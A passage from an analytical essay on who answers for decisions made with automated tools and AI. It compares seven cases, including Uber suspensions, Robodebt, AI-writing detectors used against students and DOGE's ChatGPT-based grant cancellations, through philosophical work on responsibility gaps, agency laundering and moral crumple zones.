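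If this carries over to other jobs, a reviewer who cares about her own position has good reason to agree with the software whenever it recommends the usual course. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, she will look as if she has automation bias, but she may have noticed the error and decided not to risk overriding it. Better training would not change her behaviour. Her employer would have to protect people who override the software in good faith and turn out to be wrong, much as Wascher's colleagues stood by her after the runway collision.

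These experiments measure blame, and in the doctor's case liability. They asked nobody who ought to explain the decision or correct it.

### From the laboratory to an institution

Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to rules, examples or a dial, so they can attribute the difference in honesty to the form of instruction. A court case or an inquiry cannot isolate a cause this way. Nobody can say with similar confidence how many humanities grants DOGE cancelled because it used ChatGPT, since it might have cancelled most of them anyway.

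But laboratory participants usually work alone, for a few minutes and for small sums. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that the die-roll and tax tasks left out social factors such as collusion between coworkers. Withnell worked under a superior whom staff were afraid to contradict, and experiments that tempt people with 25 cents do not reproduce that fear. Institutional pressure could make people more dishonest than the experiments suggest, or fear of an audit could make them less so.

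Researchers who test reviewers need enough errors to measure, so they plant many. Three of the six recommendations the doctors saw were wrong. A misconduct officer may see one false accusation in a hundred. After 99 correct flags, she has good reason to trust the next one, and she may have stopped looking closely. An hour-long experiment will probably overestimate the share of errors she would catch over a year.

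Recruiting people with relevant training helps somewhat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion at the US Military Academy and in the general public. The Dutch civil servants' results differed from those of the other participants. Even so, civil servants taking a survey have no backlog and no supervisor counting their cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc want researchers to study the organisational and institutional challenges that these biases can create, which requires work inside the agencies.

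An agency can test its own reviewers without waiting for that research, by slipping cases it knows to be wrong into their queue. Airports test baggage screeners this way, showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags. Suppose a reviewer who handles 200 fraud flags a day is given ten planted false ones over a week and approves them all. A reviewer who caught 30 percent of errors would approve all ten less than 3 percent of the time. The agency would then know that she isn't really checking, but it would still have to find out whether she lacks the time, the information or the confidence to reject a flag.

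## Where responsibility went in the seven cases

Planted errors can show an agency whether its reviewers are checking, but they don't give a suspended driver or an accused student an explanation. The table shows who could have given an explanation in each of the seven cases, and who eventually did. Someone "answered" if they had power over the decision and either gave reasons for it or had to change it.

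| Case | Tool | Who chose it and its threshold | Who could explain an output | Who could override it | Who had to prove what | Who answered, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | Automated verdict | Uber | Uber, which gave few details | Uber's risk team, on paper | Drivers, that evidence they had not seen was wrong | Uber, in court in 2023 and to a regulator in 2026, six years after the first French complaint |
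| Houston teachers | Metric with cutoffs | The school district, using SAS's model | Only SAS, which kept its method secret | The school board | Teachers, that a score they could not recalculate was wrong | The district, three years after teachers sued |
| Accused students | Detector | Universities; Turnitin set the threshold for sentences | Nobody in full | Misconduct officers | Students, that they wrote their own essays | Adelphi, by court order, after about 14 months |
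| Audience figures | Metric | Publishers and editors | Editors and analysts | Editors and owners | Nobody; staff could only argue | No outside body; the Post's owner commented after three days |
| Authorship and viewpoint software | Detector; political label | Readers chose Pangram, and the Los Angeles Times chose Insights | Nobody in full | Editors | Writers, that they wrote their own articles | Some editors, soon after readers complained; The New York Times made no public finding |
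| Robodebt | Automated verdict | The department; Cabinet approved it | The department | Department staff, and a tribunal case by case | Recipients, that they owed nothing | The government, nearly five years after Cabinet's approval; individual officials, after eight and eleven |
| Humanities grants | ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers | Fox, of DOGE | Nobody knew what ChatGPT took "DEI" to mean | Fox and Cavanaugh | Grantees had no chance to prove anything first | The government, in court, after 13 months |

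The periods in the last column start from different events, so they allow only a rough comparison. In every case somebody could override the tool, at least on paper. The cases differ more in whether anyone could explain the tool's output. Even an institution that understands its tool evidently may not explain it. Uber and the Australian department both knew how their procedures worked, but drivers and welfare recipients got no better answers than Houston's teachers did.

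In five of the seven cases, the person affected had to disprove the output. The other two cases had no procedure for doing so. A Post reporter could argue with her editor, and a grantee could email an acting chairman whom DOGE had already overruled.

### How the answers were lost

Uber's risk team in Kraków and the NEH's acting chairman, McDonald, were both supposed to review the software's results before they affected people. Neither made much difference. The team could clear a driver, but Uber could not show the court that the team's checks had any real influence. McDonald objected to some cancellations, but DOGE went ahead with them anyway. Both arrangements would satisfy a law that only requires a human reviewer.

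Houston was the only case in which a vendor's secrecy caused most of the damage. If SAS had disclosed its equations and the district its data, an expert could have recalculated a teacher's score. Uber used its own methods, so it could have explained a suspension at any time. Turnitin and Pangram also keep their models private, but publishing them would help an accused student much less, because a trained detector consists largely of learned numbers that don't show why it flagged a particular essay.

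Robodebt shifted the burden of proof furthest, because a recipient who did not reply could end up with a debt. Students at Australian Catholic University had to produce notes and search histories, and Alpert faced a similar demand from readers of his essay. Asking the affected person for evidence can be fair, since a student knows best how she wrote her essay and people who claim benefits have to report their income. But it is unfair when the institution could get the evidence more easily, as the department could by asking employers, or when an honest person may have no evidence to give.

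Officials also relied on one another's assurances. Cabinet trusted the department heads' signatures, and the Ombudsman depended on what the departments told him. At Adelphi, the professor and the integrity officer each thought the other had judged the case. Adding more people can make this worse. Suppose an official who knows she is the last check catches 70 percent of faulty proposals. Three officials who each assume the others have checked might catch only 20 percent each. If their mistakes are independent, 51 percent of faulty proposals would get past all three, compared with 30 percent for the single official.

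Finally, an institution can attribute its own choice to the data. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, treat this as a moral wrong. They imagine a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she appoints a committee that she knows will vote for abolition and tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided. She would do nothing wrong if she appointed the same committee because she believed in shared governance, even if she could predict the vote.

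Rubel and colleagues say that people launder their agency if they are responsible for some matter, give another person or process a part in it, and credit that person or process with a quality such as neutrality. Doing so must also hide their own part and leave them without a proper account of what happened. The examples include teacher evaluation and Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares and drivers' earnings at busy times. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said that the market set the price. Rubel and colleagues reply that Uber designed the pay differences and used them to get drivers onto the road. They do not object to the app's reminders that a driver is close to her earnings goal, because Uber's part in those is obvious.

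The Post's cuts fit this definition only partly. Bezos said the data showed where to focus, but the executive editor also told staff plainly that the savings target was one reason for the cuts. In the humanities case, McDonald's signature first obscured DOGE's part, and the government's lawyers later obscured it again by attributing the classifications to ChatGPT.

Two newsroom examples fit none of these patterns well. Gawker's writers knew the formula, could see their numbers and knew who could fire them. The formula may have been harmful, but Gawker was open about it. Readers who post Pangram screenshots can damage a writer's reputation, but they can't withdraw an article. The editor is responsible for explaining what happens to it, and the editors of The Wall Street Journal did explain their decision.

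### The argument over a responsibility gap

Philosophers disagree about whether technology can leave a harm with nobody responsible for it. The debate began with Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A machine's operating manual normally describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it does not, the manufacturer is.

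Learning machines upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a machine learns partly by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over it to be fairly held responsible, and that society must either give up such machines or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

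He exempts conventional programs, whose errors he always attributes to the programmer. This covers Robodebt's averaging and almost certainly the counting of page views. It probably also covers Houston's scores, which came from a statistical model with set equations, and the dozens of rules in Uber's fraud program. Secrecy made some of these hard to check, but their makers still controlled them.

Detectors and ChatGPT are closer to what he describes. They are trained neural networks, and he explains that people can learn what such a network has stored only by testing how it behaves. But Turnitin's guidance, which warns about false positives, works much like his operating manual. Because the university was told to expect false flags, it is responsible under his own traditional rule for what it does after one.

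Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He argues that knowing how often lifts fail is no guarantee against a particular failure, so it does not settle who is responsible for it. That is reasonable for a lift, because nobody can step in before the executive misses his meeting. At a university, somebody has to open a misconduct case and can look at other evidence first. The university only needs to know that the detector will flag some honest students, not which ones.

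His argument also relies on situations where human supervision is impossible "in principle or for economic reasons". These reasons are very different. Nobody can steer a vehicle on Mars in real time, because radio signals take many minutes to arrive. The Melbourne tutor could have investigated who wrote an essay, but the university did not pay for the time. An institution that chooses not to pay for supervision can answer for that choice.

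Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame, because nobody intended the harm or could have foreseen or prevented it.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions to one another, such as a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software produced a diagnosis.
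- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation of a public agency's decision.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the will to fulfil it.

This division fits the cases better than a single gap does. Houston is a clear example of the public gap, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute partly to outsourcing to private companies. Another cause is that discretion moves from officials who meet citizens to the people who write the software. The Australian department did something similar when it stopped having compliance officers contact employers and recipients. A marker who can't say why the detector highlighted a sentence is in the same position as the doctor.

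The fourth gap, in active responsibility, is the hardest to apply. One of the paper's examples is a soldier who knows the law but cannot resist pressure to use a weapon illegally. McDonald resembles this soldier because he saw that some grants were wrongly on the list and still let DOGE use his name. So does Withnell, to the extent that his superior had worn him down. But Withnell also deliberately deceived another department, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. If an active responsibility gap includes every failure to do one's duty, it includes lying, and "gap" is a misleadingly mild word for that.

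Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that better explanations of software or new liability rules alone would be enough. They want institutions to design the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and fits what people can do. Robodebt failed the first requirement because it did not respond to what a person earned each fortnight. An arrangement that gives a reviewer 200 files a shift fails the second. Their doubt about explanations also applies to Adelphi, where even a perfect explanation of Turnitin's score would not have given Newby a separate appeals officer.

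Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates such a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as two possibilities, neither of which leaves a gap. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible. If they cannot, and a machine is not the sort of thing anyone can properly blame, then the demand for a culprit was mistaken.

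The first possibility describes most of what happened in the seven cases. But the people harmed may be unable to reach the person responsible. Someone at Adelphi was responsible in Newby's case, but this did not help Newby until a judge made the university act. The second possibility is less convincing when the harm is severe. Even a victim who is wrong to demand a culprit may be right to ask for the decision to be changed. According to Danaher, Tigard also thinks it may be appropriate to hold some machines responsible in some ways. Even if that is right, the grantees could not have asked ChatGPT for their money.

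Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which every option violates a real obligation. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will wrong someone whatever she does. People may deny that such a choice is tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or hand it to someone else. Handing it over moves the distress to another person, as when Facebook pays moderators to look at traumatic posts. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it could spare everyone, but only if people then accept that nobody has to take the blame.

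The overbooked flight is a small-scale choice of this kind, because someone with a good reason to travel may have to stay behind. Danaher accepts that drawing lots can be a fair way out of some dilemmas, and a lottery at the gate would spare the attendant from weighing a passenger bound for a funeral against a family. But he would delegate only to a reliable system that takes account of the competing moral claims, and the airline's points table ignores them. The airline also created the shortage by selling too many tickets.

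Most of the other decisions are not tragic. Whether Newby wrote his essay was a question of fact, and the Australian waiter did not owe the money. The Post's choice of which desks to close comes closest to being tragic, because a paper that cannot afford all of them will lose something valuable whichever it keeps. But Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and subscriptions measure only one of the values at stake. He also defends systems that deliberately leave the trade-offs obscure, because spelling them out brings the burden back. Obscuring them might comfort an editor, but it would leave a dismissed reporter with even less to dispute.

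His critics object that whoever delegates a choice stays responsible for the result. Danaher describes an argument by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who imagines hospital managers letting software divide a budget between treatments. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided it themselves, and Di Nucci argues that using software doesn't change that. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is painful, as when two farmers take a dispute to an arbitrator. But an arbitrator hears both farmers, while in none of the seven cases could people present their side to the tool.

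Part of this dispute is about what responsibility means. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that a key question is how much weight to give the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being a fair target of resentment, there may well be no one responsible for a harm that no one could foresee. If it means having to give others one's reasons, the institution that chose to use the tool can nearly always do so.

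### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Responsibility was hard to trace long before machine learning. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the **problem of many hands**, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci show how AI can add to the problem. When an automated car crashes, the driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers and several public agencies may all be involved, and each may have a legitimate excuse.

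Robodebt involved many people in two welfare departments, the Department of Finance and Cabinet. The tax office also contributed by supplying annual incomes that were correct for its own purposes. A recipient could hardly have worked out who had made the mistake. Two inquiries with the power to compel evidence established what most of the leading officials had done, though their findings differed on some of them, including Morrison. The number of people involved made it slow and expensive to trace responsibility, but it was still possible.

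Only two people drew up the lists in the humanities grants case, which makes it a poor example, but the Adelphi case shows that two people are enough for each to leave the decision to the other.

In a **moral crumple zone**, blame lands too easily on one person, which is almost the reverse of the problem of many hands. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a collision. Danaher cites her work on automated driving, where the human user may unfairly take the blame for a crash although the system's owners control its design. The two problems can combine, because when many people contribute to a result, they can all blame the person in the crumple zone.

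The gate attendant fits this description, at least when it comes to passengers' anger. So do the teachers at Australian Catholic University, who said they were held responsible for a process they did not control. McDonald fits only partly. He had little influence in practice, but he had legal authority and agreed to the use of his signature.

The courts and regulators mostly avoided this mistake. The Amsterdam court did not blame the staff in Kraków for Uber's procedure, and the judge in Houston did not blame principals for SAS's calculations. More often, an error harmed the person being scored, who lost an income, a degree result or a tax refund. But these cases attracted lawyers and journalists. A company that quietly dismisses a junior reviewer after a mistake would probably never appear in this list, so crumple zones may be more common than the seven cases suggest.

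### Unassignable or only unassigned

In each case, an investigator could name the institution that made the main decision, and often the people. Any blame deserved for these decisions could have been assigned, but was not. Uber set the rating cutoff, and Houston's board added low growth scores to its reasons for ending contracts. Adelphi's integrity officer refused the appeal. Bezos wanted the newsroom's budget halved, and Fox typed the question about DEI.

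Responsibility for some harms is harder to assign. If the nursing student Madeleine did miss out on a graduate job because her results were withheld, the detector, the university's delay and a hospital's preferences may all have contributed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the whole loss, but the university could still explain the delay.

When a system fails even though everyone was careful, there may be nobody to blame. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. A bridge can collapse although its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers keep failures as rare as the technology allows and reduce the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the hard question is still unsettled: what reasonable care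 means for these systems.

Suppose an agency has carefully tested a formula for disability claims and found it more accurate than its officials, but the formula wrongly refuses a woman whom an official would have accepted. If the agency could not have known this, perhaps nobody is to blame. Someone can still answer for the refusal by explaining it to her and reversing it. None of the seven cases is a good test of answerability without blame, because in each one critics could point to a precaution the institution had skipped or a choice it had not explained.

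Institutions can also fail to answer for a result when liability is clear, because a large institution may find it cheaper to pay than to explain. Uber's drivers still had no proper explanation when an Amsterdam court penalised the company for withholding it. The Australian government agreed to pay compensation for Robodebt, without admitting liability, years before the Royal Commission established how the scheme had come about.

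The reverse happened with Withnell and Wilson. The public learned much more about their conduct from their compelled answers, but those answers were no use to prosecutors. The merit of that exchange depends on what one wants from an inquiry, and a recipient who had lost her savings might reasonably want both public answers and evidence that prosecutors can use.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The terms suggest that in the first, people don't know who is responsible, and in the second, the wrong people have control. On that reading, Robodebt's recipients mainly faced an epistemic gap. The NEH had a control misalignment, because two outsiders used the power over grants that legally belonged to its chair.

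### What restored an answer

Courts produced the firmest results, but mostly for people who could bring a case. Newby got his record cleared after his family had spent six figures, but the judge did not decide who wrote his essay. The Houston teachers had a union behind them, and after three years the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not check. SAS never revealed how it had calculated the scores. The grantees learned exactly what DOGE had done and won back their grants, though perhaps not the money straight away. In Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded that it could not prove a debt by averaging, which ended the practice for everyone, but the concession did not show who had ignored the warnings.

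Complaining to a regulator is less of a burden on the complainant. A human rights organisation brought the French drivers' complaint, and the Dutch authority investigated it. But the drivers waited six years, and none of the fine goes to them. Australia's Ombudsman took about three months, but he reached the wrong conclusion after the departments misled his office. His finding probably made things worse, because the department resumed the scheme.

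The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption commission gave the fullest account of why a system had gone wrong. They also came latest, after the government had taken the money and some of the officials had retired. Two mothers had to give evidence about their sons' deaths. The inquiries could not repair that harm, and the second ended without a prosecution.

Journalists usually got answers the fastest. A reporter confirmed with one phone call that Druckenmiller had used AI, and the Telegraph's editor had to defend his pay plan before he had introduced it, after an email leaked. Reporting costs the affected person little money, though it may publicly link them to an accusation. But a reporter cannot compel a reply. The New York Times did not respond to questions about Alpert's essay, and the Post did not say whether one of its guest writers had broken its rules.

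Access to records seems to have mattered as much as the type of body involved. DOGE's use of ChatGPT became known only after the judge demanded more documents, and Newby's case depended partly on an email from his own professor. The Robodebt class action won more compensation after the Royal Commission exposed what officials knew. Uber's drivers, by contrast, did not get the details even with a court order.

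Nearly all the people who got an answer had help from a union, an association, a campaign group or a family with money. The seven cases are therefore weak evidence of how often people get an answer without such help. These records would not include a suspended driver who didn't join a complaint, or a student who accepted a zero because a lawyer would have cost too much.
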